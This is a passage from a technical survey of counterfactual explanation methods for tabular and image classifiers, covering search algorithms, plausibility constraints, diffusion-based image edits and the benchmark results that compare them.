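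Genetic algorithms use earlier results to guide the search. The program scores a population of candidates, combines the best ones, alters some values at random, and repeats. DiCE offers this as an alternative to gradient descent. Because the program only compares scores, the objective can include a plain count of changed features, which has no useful gradient. DANCE, by Bobek and colleagues, also minimises this count, but it searches by proposing new candidates that resemble the best ones so far more than they resemble the rest. In their benchmark, DANCE's counterfactuals changed significantly fewer features than those of every rival, though this is the same count that DANCE minimises. None of these methods can guarantee that no closer counterfactual exists.

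### Starting from a real case

NICE finds the nearest past case that had the other outcome and copies its values into the factual input, one feature at a time, until the decision flips. If the three-tree lender's nearest approved customer has an income of 50 and a debt of 8, copying the debt alone gains one vote and copying the income alone gains two, so the search can stop at (50, 12). The distance from the factual input is then 2.0, well above the optimum of 1.17, because NICE copies the customer's income of 50 instead of stopping at the threshold of 45.

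NICE needs only the model's predictions and a store of past cases. If the model approves the chosen case, copying all its values must flip the decision, so a valid counterfactual always exists, though it may break a constraint on what the applicant can change. In Pal and colleagues' benchmark, NICE found usable counterfactuals for 98.9% of queries, second only to DASH, but came within 5% of the best distance on just 14.6%. It takes longer when it has more cases to compare. With eight-layer networks, its median time was 8 milliseconds with about 5,000 training cases and 0.8 seconds with 120,000. An explanation that copies every value is also a privacy risk, because it discloses a real customer's record.

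### Training a generator

A company that explains thousands of decisions a day can train a second model, called a generator, to produce the counterfactuals. The generator takes an input and outputs a changed version. During training, it is penalized when the change fails to flip the original model's decision and for the size of the change. Some generators need the original model's gradients during training, while others learn by trial and error from its outputs. Once trained, the generator produces each counterfactual in a single pass, but the counterfactual is not guaranteed to flip the decision, so the company still has to check it with the original model.

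Training a generator also allows requirements that span several people. Ezzeddine and colleagues describe two applicants with comparable finances, one of whom is told she needs another 10,000 in salary and the other that he needs a co-signer and a better credit score. A search that treats each applicant separately cannot detect this discrepancy. The researchers train a generator by reinforcement learning and reward it for giving comparable options to similar individuals and to different demographic groups.

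*Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) compared the speed of several methods on records of computer attacks. A generator called VCNet was fastest, though it can give only one explanation per case. A diffusion model, which turns noise into a record over many small steps, came second after being distilled into a faster version. FACE, another method that looks for realistic counterfactuals, took five minutes per explanation.

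A method with a trained component can still be slow if it has to run a search for each case. CCHVAE, which searches an autoencoder's compressed representation, failed to return explanations in reasonable time on two of the three attack datasets.

### What the benchmarks agree on

CARLA (2021) was among the first libraries to put several methods, datasets and measures into one framework, and Pal and colleagues still use its measures. It did not standardise the models, data preparation or constraints, so two teams could use CARLA and get results that were not comparable. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) standardised all three for 14 methods and 18 datasets, and found that no method was best on every measure. Gradient methods such as the 2017 method gave counterfactuals that were close to the original input but could fall where there is little data, while DiCE changed few features.

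Pal and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off between reliability, distance and speed:

| Method | Usable answers | Within 5% of the best distance found | Median distance relative to the best | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 99.4% | 94.6% | 1.00 | 0.061 |
| Gradient descent (2017) | 93.0% | 37.5% | 1.19 | 1.583 |
| NICE | 98.9% | 14.6% | 1.49 | 0.023 |
| DiCE (gradient version) | 94.5% | 8.0% | 1.44 | 0.001 |
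| Growing Spheres | 74.1% | 8.0% | 1.63 | 0.014 |

Run times are the least comparable of these numbers across studies. The 2017 method is the slowest of the ten in this benchmark but the fastest in CEL, where it took under a second and the slowest method took more than 470 seconds. Pal and colleagues rewrote every method in the same programming language, and the number of restarts alone can change the time tenfold. OCEAN took about one second on the breast cancer data in *Counterfactual Maps* but a median of seven seconds in the later solver comparison, which included set-up time and used stricter numerical settings.

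Furman and colleagues also tested methods that give the same advice to a whole population. AReS looks for one fixed change that suits everyone, and it flipped only 17% of decisions on the income data. GLOBE-CE fixes the direction of the change but lets the amount vary from person to person, and it flipped nearly all decisions. A lender using this method could publish "reduce your debt" as general advice but would still have to work out the amount for each applicant.

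The table matches methods to the model and the available access.

| Model | Access | Method | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Coefficients | Integer programming | Best permitted change, or proof that none works | Only as precise as the list of changes |
| Forest with one vote per tree | All trees | MaxSAT | Closest counterfactual | Slow if trees give fractional scores |
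| Forest or boosted trees with scores | All trees | Constraint programming or OCEAN | Closest counterfactual | Seconds to minutes per answer |
| Forest with many queries | All trees | Counterfactual map | Closest counterfactual | Preparation after every retraining |
| Small ReLU network | All weights | Integer programming | Closest counterfactual, if it finishes | Often times out from four layers |
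| Larger ReLU network | All weights | DASH | Checked answer, no proof of closeness | Can miss an existing counterfactual |
| Other differentiable model | Gradients | Descent with restarts | None | Distant answers with needless changes |
| Any | Outputs | Growing Spheres or a genetic algorithm | None | Many queries, poor with many features |
| Any | Outputs and past cases | NICE | Valid if the copied case is, before constraints | Overshoots the threshold |
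| Any, with heavy traffic | Outputs or gradients for training | Trained generator | None | Needs checking and retraining |

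## Keeping the result plausible

The closest valid counterfactual often describes a person unlike anyone in the data. One reason is that the search stops just past the decision boundary, and a boundary that separates two groups well usually runs through the empty space between them. Another is that the smallest change often alters one feature without altering others that normally change with it.

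*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) gives a small example of this, with 10,000 points drawn from three clusters and a model that assigns the target class whenever the second feature exceeds 6. For points in the lower-right cluster, Growing Spheres and the integer-programming method for linear models raised the second feature without changing the first. This put their counterfactuals in the upper-right corner, where no data are expected.

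The model also returns an output for that corner, even though no training data fell there. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) trained two classifiers on a two-feature version of a standard dataset of iris flowers. Both were right on 78% of test cases. The random forest predicted one class in a small square inside another class's region, and the support vector classifier, which draws curved boundaries, assigned a questionable class to a corner far from any training data. Test accuracy rarely exposes such regions because few test cases fall in them.

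A counterfactual in a region with no data can still be valid, but following it is risky. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) describes an applicant who makes the suggested changes and gets the loan. If the model had little evidence about people with her new profile, she runs a high risk of defaulting.

Researchers disagree about how much plausibility requires. Ezzeddine and colleagues require every value in a counterfactual to fall within the observed range and the whole profile not to be an outlier. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, require the counterfactual to resemble real cases of the target class. This second standard is stricter, because a profile typical of people who were refused can meet the first and still fail it.

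### Staying where the data are

The most direct remedy is a density constraint. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, look for the closest x′ that gets the target output and satisfies p(x′) > γ, where p is the density of the data and γ is the lowest density the user will accept. Since nobody knows p exactly, a program has to estimate it. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every training case and adds up the heights of the bumps at x′. Raising γ excludes more regions with little data, but it also pushes the counterfactual further from the applicant and may leave none.

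A nearest-neighbour constraint avoids estimating p by accepting x′ only if, say, its five nearest approved cases all lie within a set distance. Neither constraint gives an expert a rule to inspect or correct. Bobek and colleagues' method, DANCE, instead penalizes violations of relationships between features, such as a linear link between two quantities or a zero probability that a man is pregnant. It can learn these relationships from data or take them from an expert. The researchers treat them as plausibility constraints and don't claim they are causal laws.

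### Paths through real cases

A counterfactual can sit among real customers and still be out of reach. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants who are told to double their salary, which may be hard without gaining skills first. Their method, FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), therefore looks for a populated route as well as a populated destination:

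1. Make each training case a point in a graph.
2. Connect cases that are close together, leaving out forbidden transitions such as a change of sex.
3. Give each connection a cost equal to its length multiplied by a penalty that grows as the density at its midpoint falls.
4. Mark as possible destinations the cases that the model approves with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region.
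5. Find the cheapest path from the applicant to one of them.

In the FACE experiments, the penalty was the negative logarithm of the density. Suppose an applicant could reach an approved case by one jump of length 10 with a midpoint density of 0.01, or by two steps of length 7, each with a midpoint density of 0.3. The jump has a penalized length of 10 × 4.6 = 46, and the two steps have a total of 2 × 7 × 1.2 ≈ 17, so FACE selects the two steps even though that route is longer.

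However, each point on that path is a different person, so the path shows that people exist at every point, but not that anyone has moved from one point to the next. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) therefore describes it as a hypothesis that a change is actionable if such a path exists.

The thresholds also matter a great deal. On an artificial dataset, Poyiadzi and colleagues found no counterfactual with strict settings, a good one with looser settings, and a bad one when they loosened the settings further. Memory is another limit. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) ran FACE on only a sample of the data because the implementation it used needs memory that grows with the square of the number of cases.

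### Searching an autoencoder's codes

An autoencoder is a neural network made of an encoder, which compresses a record into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the record from that code. A variational autoencoder also learns to spread its codes so that a small change to a code produces another realistic record. A program can therefore search for counterfactuals among the codes instead of the records.

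REVISE, by Joshi and colleagues, encodes the applicant's file and then changes the code by gradient descent to minimize an objective like the 2017 one, computed on the decoded file. It stops when the decoded file crosses the decision boundary.

The decoded file can still be impossible. For one credit-card client, REVISE suggested a most recent bill of about 2,060 but a largest bill over the past six months of about 1,549. Joshi and colleagues note the contradiction and suggest that searching over the original features with explicit constraints could remove it. The integer-programming method produced a similar contradiction for the same client, raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 but leaving the largest payment in six months at 110.

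C-CHVAE, by Pawelczyk and colleagues, needs no gradients from the explained model. It samples codes shell by shell, as in Growing Spheres, and decodes each sample before passing it to the model. Fixed features such as age stay unchanged and influence which codes count as similar. If the search leaves the range of codes seen in training, C-CHVAE reports that no counterfactual fits the data.

On two credit datasets, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were less often outliers than those of three other methods, by as much as 20 percentage points on one dataset. But the largest change they required of the applicant in any one feature tended to be bigger on both datasets. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured the difficulty of a change by how many percentiles the feature must move. In their example, raising a monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 means moving from the 40th percentile to the 95th.

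A counterfactual that is realistic and requires only small changes may still include a change of race. To prevent this, *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) adds hard constraints from experts and softer ones inferred from the data to a variational autoencoder.

### Connection to a correct training case

Laugel and colleagues instead require a counterfactual to be justified, meaning that a continuous path connects it to a training case the model classifies correctly, and the model gives every point on that path the same output as the counterfactual. A counterfactual in an isolated pocket of a random forest's decision regions fails this test.

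The test first finds the correctly classified training case of the other class that is nearest to the case being explained. It fills the area around the case being explained, out to that distance, with random points and keeps those that the model assigns to the other class. It then links points that lie close together. Any group linked to the training case is justified. For the remaining groups, the test samples wider and wider shells to see whether they connect to another correctly classified case. Groups that never connect to one are unjustified.

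Laugel and colleagues applied the test to four datasets, using forests of 200 trees and, for one dataset, also a support vector classifier. Between 29% and 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified pocket nearby. The highest figure came from data on reoffending, where unjustified points made up an average of 27% of the nearby counterfactuals. They then ran three existing search methods on the cases most at risk. Between 63% and 100% of the resulting counterfactuals were justified, depending on the method and dataset, so the searches often landed outside the pockets, but the methods could not detect them.

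A counterfactual can pass the test and still be far from any data. Logistic regression has a single flat boundary, so all approved points are connected to each other and all of them are justified. A counterfactual in the upper-right corner of Pawelczyk and colleagues' example would therefore pass.

### Measures that disagree

Several common scores for plausibility can rank the same counterfactuals differently. Take the linear lender of the earlier sections, which approves the applicant with a debt of 12 once her income reaches 39. Suppose it has ten approved customers, all with debts of 12. Five have incomes of 40, 40.5, 41, 41.5 and 42, and the other five have incomes of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. Three valid counterfactuals then score as follows, with lower scores meaning more plausible:

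| Suggested income | Distance to nearest approved customer | Local outlier factor | Average distance to all approved customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 1 | 1.7 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 8 | 11.0 | 14.5 |
| 57 | 3 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

The local outlier factor compares the density around a point's neighbours with the density around the point itself (the table uses two neighbours). A value near 1 is ordinary, and larger values mean the point is more isolated. Judged by nearest distance, 39 is more plausible than 57. The local outlier factor reverses that order, because a gap of 1 is wide among customers who are 0.5 apart, while a gap of 3 is normal among customers who are 5 apart. Pawelczyk and colleagues use a simpler ratio based on the same idea, taken from *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019).

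Altmeyer and colleagues average over many target-class cases, so that one odd neighbour cannot make a counterfactual look plausible. In this example, an income of 50, in the middle of the gap, is by this average as plausible as 57 and more plausible than 39.

Reconstruction error is the difference between a record and the autoencoder's rebuilt version of it. A linear autoencoder that stores one number per customer could rebuild all ten files perfectly, since only income varies. It would also rebuild all three counterfactuals perfectly, including the one in the gap. A low error therefore means a record follows the pattern the autoencoder learned, which may extend to income ranges with no customers.

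### Realism from a second model

Density estimates and autoencoders are separate models, trained on the data independently of the model being explained. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that they can therefore hide that model's faults. They tested three methods on a simple network that recognises handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, using each to turn a nine into a seven. The 2017 method returned an image almost identical to the nine, a method that minimises the network's uncertainty returned something like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned a much more convincing seven. The network classified all three as sevens with high probability, so we can't use validity to determine which image best reflects what the network has learned. REVISE's image was also partly shaped by the autoencoder.

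One proposal is to compare counterfactuals with samples drawn from the explained model itself. Each sample starts as random values, which are repeatedly adjusted to raise the model's raw score for the target class, with a little noise added at each step. The resulting samples approximate typical members of that class according to the model. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real cases of the class.

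Their own method, ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals), searches by gradient descent, as the 2017 method does, but adds two penalties. The first is the model's energy, which is the negative of its raw score for the target class. The second penalizes counterfactuals for which several labels remain reasonable. It identifies those labels with conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out data to calibrate which labels are reasonable for an input. ECCCo does not use a second model of the data.

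Altmeyer and colleagues tested it on eight datasets. The table shows results for California housing data when the model being explained is either an ensemble of ordinary networks or an ensemble of networks that also learned to generate realistic cases.

| Explained model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
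| Ordinary networks | 2017 method | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Networks that also generate | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Networks that also generate | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Networks that also generate | 2017 method | 1.71 | 0.99 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were about equally plausible for both ensembles (0.58 and 0.59), so a developer who saw only those could not tell which ensemble had learned realistic patterns. But the implausibility of ECCCo's counterfactuals fell from 1.94 for one ensemble to 0.69 for the other. This contrast supports the objection better than the unfaithfulness scores do, because those differ by less than 10% between ECCCo and the 2017 method on the ordinary networks.

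The unfaithfulness score also favours ECCCo by construction, since both depend on the model's energy. Energy is an uncertain guide to what an ordinary classifier has learned, because adding the same amount to the raw scores of all classes changes the energy but leaves every prediction unchanged. Two networks that agree on every input can therefore yield different samples. The score requires gradients, so it cannot be computed for decision trees.

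### Training the model to have plausible counterfactuals

If a model's faithful counterfactuals are implausible, its owner can change the model. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) does this by generating counterfactuals during training. In each round, the program picks some training cases, assigns each a random target class, and searches for counterfactuals against the current version of the model. Training then lowers the energy of real cases in the target class and raises the energy of the counterfactuals, which makes unrealistic ones harder to reach in later rounds. The program also saves unfinished counterfactuals whose changes are still tiny and uses them as adversarial examples, to make the model's predictions less sensitive to such changes. The plausibility penalty exempts features that people cannot change, such as age, so the model has to make counterfactuals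 realistic through the other features.

The researchers compared this with conventional training on nine datasets, using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals. These are the results for the four real tables:

| Dataset | Implausibility (average distance) | Implausibility (difference between distributions) | Cost with age fixed | Valid counterfactuals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | No significant change | −34% | No significant change | 99% → 68% |
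| California housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | −50% | +18% | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% | 100% → 94% |

The headline reduction of up to 90% comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles. On the real tables, the reduction in average distance is about a tenth or nothing, but comparing the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real cases gives much larger reductions. The averages cover only valid counterfactuals. On the census and card-default data, more than a quarter of searches failed after the new training, so some of the improvement may come from the hardest cases dropping out. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would raise validity, and that the training is meant to remove easy but unrealistic solutions.

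The training left accuracy on ordinary test data largely unchanged except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where accuracy fell substantially. The model also became more sensitive to age there, even though age was the feature the training was supposed to protect. Resistance to adversarial attacks improved on all datasets.

In an ablation relevant to the dispute about second models, generating the training counterfactuals with REVISE instead of ECCCo usually led to smaller and more variable gains. The researchers had expected this, since a model can learn little about its own faults from examples whose realism comes from an autoencoder.

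Only someone who controls the model can use counterfactual training. An outside auditor has to explain the model as it is. A lender can retrain its model, but it cannot use the new model to explain last month's refusals, because those decisions came from the old one.

### When to show the implausible one

Suppose a random forest refuses the applicant at a debt of 12 but would approve her at 13, because its splits happen to overlap that way. No approved customer is near that point. A search confined to regions with approved customers would return a higher income instead, which is better advice, but the lender's developer would not see the fault. Laugel and colleagues intend their test as a diagnostic tool, and here it would identify the approval at 13 as unjustified.

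Implausible counterfactuals also matter when people can choose what they submit. A fraudster can fill in a loan application with details unlike a typical customer's, and a search restricted to typical customers will miss those details. The gap is less urgent if the lender verifies every field against outside records, because a fictitious application is then unlikely to reach the model.

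## Counterfactual images

When the 2017 search runs on a photograph, it usually returns a picture that looks identical to the original. The result is valid, because the classifier gives the target answer, and close, because the distance is tiny, but a person comparing the two pictures learns nothing. Such a picture is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly, often invisibly, so that the model gives a wrong output.

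Changes too small to see can flip an image classifier's decision, partly because images have so many features. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels contains 49,152 brightness values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, and a classifier multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.001, moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 49,152 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.49. Each value has then moved by fewer than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The loan applicant's file had only two features, so any change that flipped the decision had to be visible in at least one of them.

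### Adversarial example or explanation?

Searches for adversarial examples and for counterfactuals use much the same mathematics. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares popular methods of both kinds, identifies conditions under which they are equivalent, and derives limits on how much their results can differ. Equivalent methods differ only in purpose, since an attacker wants a change that nobody notices, while someone explaining a model wants one that people can see and name.

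*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues for a formal difference based on the true label: the model must misclassify an adversarial example but need not misclassify a counterfactual. Suppose a program edits a photograph of an unsmiling woman until the classifier outputs "smiling". The edited picture is adversarial if she still isn't smiling, because the classifier is then wrong, but not if the edit has given her a smile.

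A stricter rule would accept a counterfactual image only if its true class had changed. This would exclude images altered only by invisible noise, but it would also exclude images that reveal a fault in the classifier. If reddening a person's cheeks is enough to make the classifier output "smiling", the classifier is wrong because the person's expression hasn't changed, but the edit is visible, so a developer can see what to investigate.

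### Robust classifiers and generative models

One remedy is to change the classifier through adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while it learns and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. Invisible changes then rarely alter the network's prediction, so an attack on the finished network tends to change something a person can see. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) points out that this training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images, a serious drawback in medicine. Adversarial training also doesn't help someone who needs to explain an existing classifier that is not robust.

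The other remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and limits the search with a generative model trained to produce realistic images. This carries the risk to faithfulness that Altmeyer and colleagues found with REVISE. Early methods used variational autoencoders, as in DiVE, or generative adversarial networks, as in STEEX. A generative adversarial network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

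Both kinds of model struggled with detail. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie reran DiVE on a classifier that detects smiles in CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity portraits. DiVE changed the classifier's answer for only 44.6% of the images. Running the search for 100 steps raised this to 92.0%, but a face-recognition network then matched only 73.4% of the edited faces to the originals. Their own method, DiME, was the first counterfactual method to use a diffusion model. It changed the classifier's answer for 97.6% of the images, and the network matched 98.3% of the edited faces to the originals.

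### Adding noise and steering its removal

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. To make the training data, a program mixes each image x with random noise ε:

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The step number t sets the amount of noise, and α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. When α_t is 0.64, for example, the noisy image is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. The network learns to reverse these steps one at a time, so it can turn pure noise into a new, realistic image.

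A counterfactual has to resemble the factual image, so the program adds only some of the noise. DiME works as follows:

1. Add noise to the factual image up to step τ. DiME uses τ = 60 out of 200, which hides fine detail but keeps the overall layout.
2. Have the diffusion model predict the average μ and spread Σ of the slightly cleaner images that could come next.
3. Replace μ with μ − Σ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of a loss L. The loss is low when the classifier favours the target class and the image resembles the original.
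4. Draw the next image from around the shifted average, and repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.
5. Run the classifier on the result. If the answer has not changed, give the target class more weight in L and start again.

The diffusion model fills in the hidden detail realistically, and the gradient steers it towards a feature such as a smiling mouth. Without the gradient, the same process changed the classifier's prediction for only 8.6% of the images.

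### Getting a gradient from an ordinary classifier

The steering gradient has to come from the classifier, but most classifiers are trained only on clean images, and their gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. When Jeanneret and colleagues computed the gradient on the noisy image, the method succeeded for 19.7% of the images, compared with 97.9% for DiME. Using the gradient computed on the original photograph at every step raised the rate to 70.0%, but the images were much less realistic because that gradient does not reflect the edits already made.

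DiME solves this by removing all the remaining noise at each step, computing the classifier's gradient on the resulting clean image, and then returning to the noisy one. Tracing that gradient back through the whole denoising chain would take too much memory, so DiME divides it by √α_t instead, an approximation that follows from the noise formula. The repeated denoising is slow. It takes up to 60 steps at the start and one fewer each time, so a single explanation runs the diffusion model about 1,800 times.

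ACE, from the 2023 paper by Jeanneret and colleagues, puts the diffusion model inside the 2017 objective:

L_class(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

Here F adds a little noise to the candidate x′ and removes it again, and L_class is low when the classifier gives the filtered image the target label y′. The filter removes invisible patterns before they reach the classifier, so an ordinary adversarial attack on x′ must produce a change that survives filtering. ACE then marks the regions that changed most, restores the original pixels everywhere else, and uses the diffusion model to blend the two.

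The filter takes only a few denoising steps, so ACE can trace the gradient through all of them. ACE runs the diffusion model about 500 times per explanation and succeeds for at least 95% of images on the face and traffic datasets. It is less reliable on ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects and animals. For counterfactuals between zebras and sorrel horses, it succeeds for 47% or 81% of images, depending on the distance function.

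DVCE, the method in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), steers image generation using a gradient from a second, adversarially trained classifier. To limit this classifier's influence, DVCE keeps the steering direction within 30° of the gradient of the classifier under study. With a limit of 15° or less, the images often lacked any features of the target class.

Even when each step must stay within 30° of the studied classifier's gradient, the robust classifier can strongly influence the image. A step of length 1 at 30° moves 0.87 along that gradient and 0.5 at right angles to it, and the visible content can come entirely from the 0.5. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two classifiers' gradients while editing 100 images and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases, so the limit applied almost all the time. The paper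 concludes that the changes cannot be attributed to the studied classifier alone. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) found that the robust classifier supplied meaningful directions even when the studied classifier was random. A developer who saw the resulting pictures could wrongly conclude that the random classifier had learned meaningful features.

Latent diffusion methods add and remove noise in an autoencoder's compressed code instead of in the image itself. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for a robust classifier by first finding the region that matters most for the current label. They then repeatedly generate a complete image, run the classifier on it, and use the gradient to change only that region's part of the code. Because compression loses some detail, the decoder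 has to be adjusted to each image's background before editing. The diffusion model also receives the target label as text, so some of the "Persian cat" features in an edited image may come from the diffusion model's associations with those words rather than from what the classifier has learned.

Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers*, use one diffusion model both to classify scans and to generate counterfactuals. The model reconstructs a noisy scan with each possible label and predicts the label that most often gives the smaller error. Reconstructing the scan with the other label produces the counterfactual, so no second model can distort the explanation. On chest X-rays, however, the version that generated the counterfactuals was less accurate than the best conventional network (84.5% against 91.6%), and classifying one image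 took 3.72 seconds.

### What the scores miss

The *flip rate* is the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the target class. It measures only validity, so a method that just added adversarial noise could score 100%. Published flip rates for the same method can also differ. For ACE's edits to apparent age on CelebA, the original paper reports 99.35%, but a 2026 comparison lists 77.5%, even though the other scores match.

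*FID* (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures realism by comparing two sets of images. A pretrained network turns every image into a list of features. If m₁ and m₂ are the average features of the two sets and C₁ and C₂ are their covariances, then

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower values mean more similar sets. Researchers usually compare the edited images with the originals, and most pixels are the same in both, so a method gets a good score for leaving the picture alone. One that changed nothing would score a perfect 0. FID also depends on the number of images, and researchers usually leave out failed edits, so two methods with different flip rates may not be comparable.

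Jeanneret and colleagues proposed *sFID* to reduce the advantage of unchanged pixels. They split the dataset in two, edit the images in one part, compare them with the untouched images in the other, and average the results over ten repetitions. This correction can reverse the ranking of two methods. For age edits on CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of the portraits, ACE with L2 distance beat DiME on FID (16.4 against 18.7) but narrowly lost on sFID (28.2 against 27.8). A method that changes nothing still gets an excellent sFID because its outputs are real photographs. Neither score measures whether the classifier relies on the feature that changed.

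A common test of sparsity counts how many attributes besides the target one change, such as hair colour or make-up. This can penalize a method for revealing what the classifier relies on. If a smile classifier also relies on make-up, a counterfactual that shows this by changing both the mouth and the make-up scores worse than one that changes only the mouth.

### Faster methods in 2026

FastDiME is faster than DiME because it estimates the clean image in a single step, but the classifier receives a rougher image. Two other methods restrict DiME's edits to a region of the image. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) uses a region chosen in advance, while *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to update the region during the edit.

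*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one level instead of lowering it step by step. It mixes 60% of the original image with 40% noise and edits this mixture up to 15 times. After each edit, a separately trained network predicts the clean image in one step, and the classifier's gradient on that image determines the next edit. Regions that FiRe has started to change stay editable, and pixels outside the current region come from the original. Editing stops when the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 0.85.

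These are the results for smile edits on CelebA-HQ:

| Method | Flip rate | FID | sFID | Other attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.10 | 27.7 | 2.63 |
| ACE (L1) | 95.0% | 3.21 | 20.2 | 1.56 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.51 | 18.1 | 1.41 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 1.98 | 17.9 | 1.22 |

FiRe's image quality is only slightly better than MaskDiME's, and its main advantage is speed. Four of FiRe's six authors also wrote MaskDiME. FiRe produced 1,000 explanations of smile predictions on the smaller CelebA images in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME and with an eighth of the computation. But it needs its own clean-image network for each dataset, which took 20.4 hours to train on CelebA with four graphics processors. Someone who already had a suitable diffusion model for MaskDiME would have to generate roughly 100,000 explanations before FiRe saved time overall.

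When Zeng and colleagues added FiRe's region control to a version without it, FID fell by 79%, from 19.13 to 3.97, but sFID fell by only 20%, from 30.2 to 24.3. Most of the FID improvement may therefore come from copying more of the original pixels. At 20% noise, the flip rate dropped to 87.3% because too much of the original image survived. At 80% noise, the flip rate stayed at 99.9%, but FID rose to 12.6.

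A diffusion autoencoder stores an image as two codes, one for its content and one for the remaining fine detail. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) compares edits to the content code with ACE-style edits to pixels, for models that predict a number such as a person's age. The pixel edits changed less of the picture, while the code edits gave better images and allowed larger changes.

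*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, January 2026) introduces DiDAE, which takes its content code from CLIP, a large pretrained image model. DiDAE approximates the classifier with a linear score on that code, moves the code in a chosen direction until the score changes sign, and decodes the result. It needs no gradient search because the size of the move can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

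Bender and Morik count a flip only if a second network, trained from scratch to imitate the classifier, also gives the target answer. Noise tailored to one network's weights is unlikely to fool the other. They tested the methods on two classifiers that detect blond hair, a conventional network and a linear classifier on CLIP's codes:

| Method | Confirmed flips, conventional network | Confirmed flips, CLIP classifier | Images per second, conventional network |
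|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 20.0% | 10.5% | 0.01 |
| ACE | 26.5% | 11.5% | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 12.0% | 11.5% | 1.25 |
| SCE | 92.0% | Not applicable | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 42.0% | 49.0% | 12.04 |

The low figures for DiME and ACE suggest that many of their flips may still be partly adversarial, despite the diffusion model. SCE, an earlier method by Bender and others, smooths the classifier's gradients first. It leads DiDAE by 50 percentage points on the conventional network, although Bender and Morik describe its lead as slight. On this evidence, SCE is the better choice for a single explanation, but DiDAE is better for collecting many examples because it still yields over 200 times as many confirmed flips per second.

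The second network cannot show that the true class has changed, because it imitates the classifier, including any mistaken reliance on other features. It can therefore confirm a flip even if the person's hair has not changed colour.

### Cheekbones mistaken for a smile

Jeanneret and colleagues used ACE to look for faults in a smile classifier trained on CelebA-HQ. They noticed that the counterfactual edits often raised the cheekbones and reddened the cheeks. This suggested that the classifier relied on a shortcut, a feature that often accompanies smiling but is not a smile.

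The counterfactual images alone could not show whether the classifier relied on cheekbones, because the diffusion model might have added them to make the smile look natural. The researchers therefore photographed a person with high cheekbones who was not smiling, and the classifier still predicted a smile. Adding red make-up to the cheeks raised its confidence. They also tested a classifier that labels people young or old, whose counterfactuals often contained frowns. They photographed one person before and after frowning, against the same background, and the prediction changed from young to old.

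The photographs show how the classifiers respond to real faces, not generated ones, but there are too few to show how often the errors occur. The make-up and frown tests are more informative than the cheekbone test because they compare the same person with and without the feature. Someone with high cheekbones may also differ from other people in many other ways that affect the classifier.

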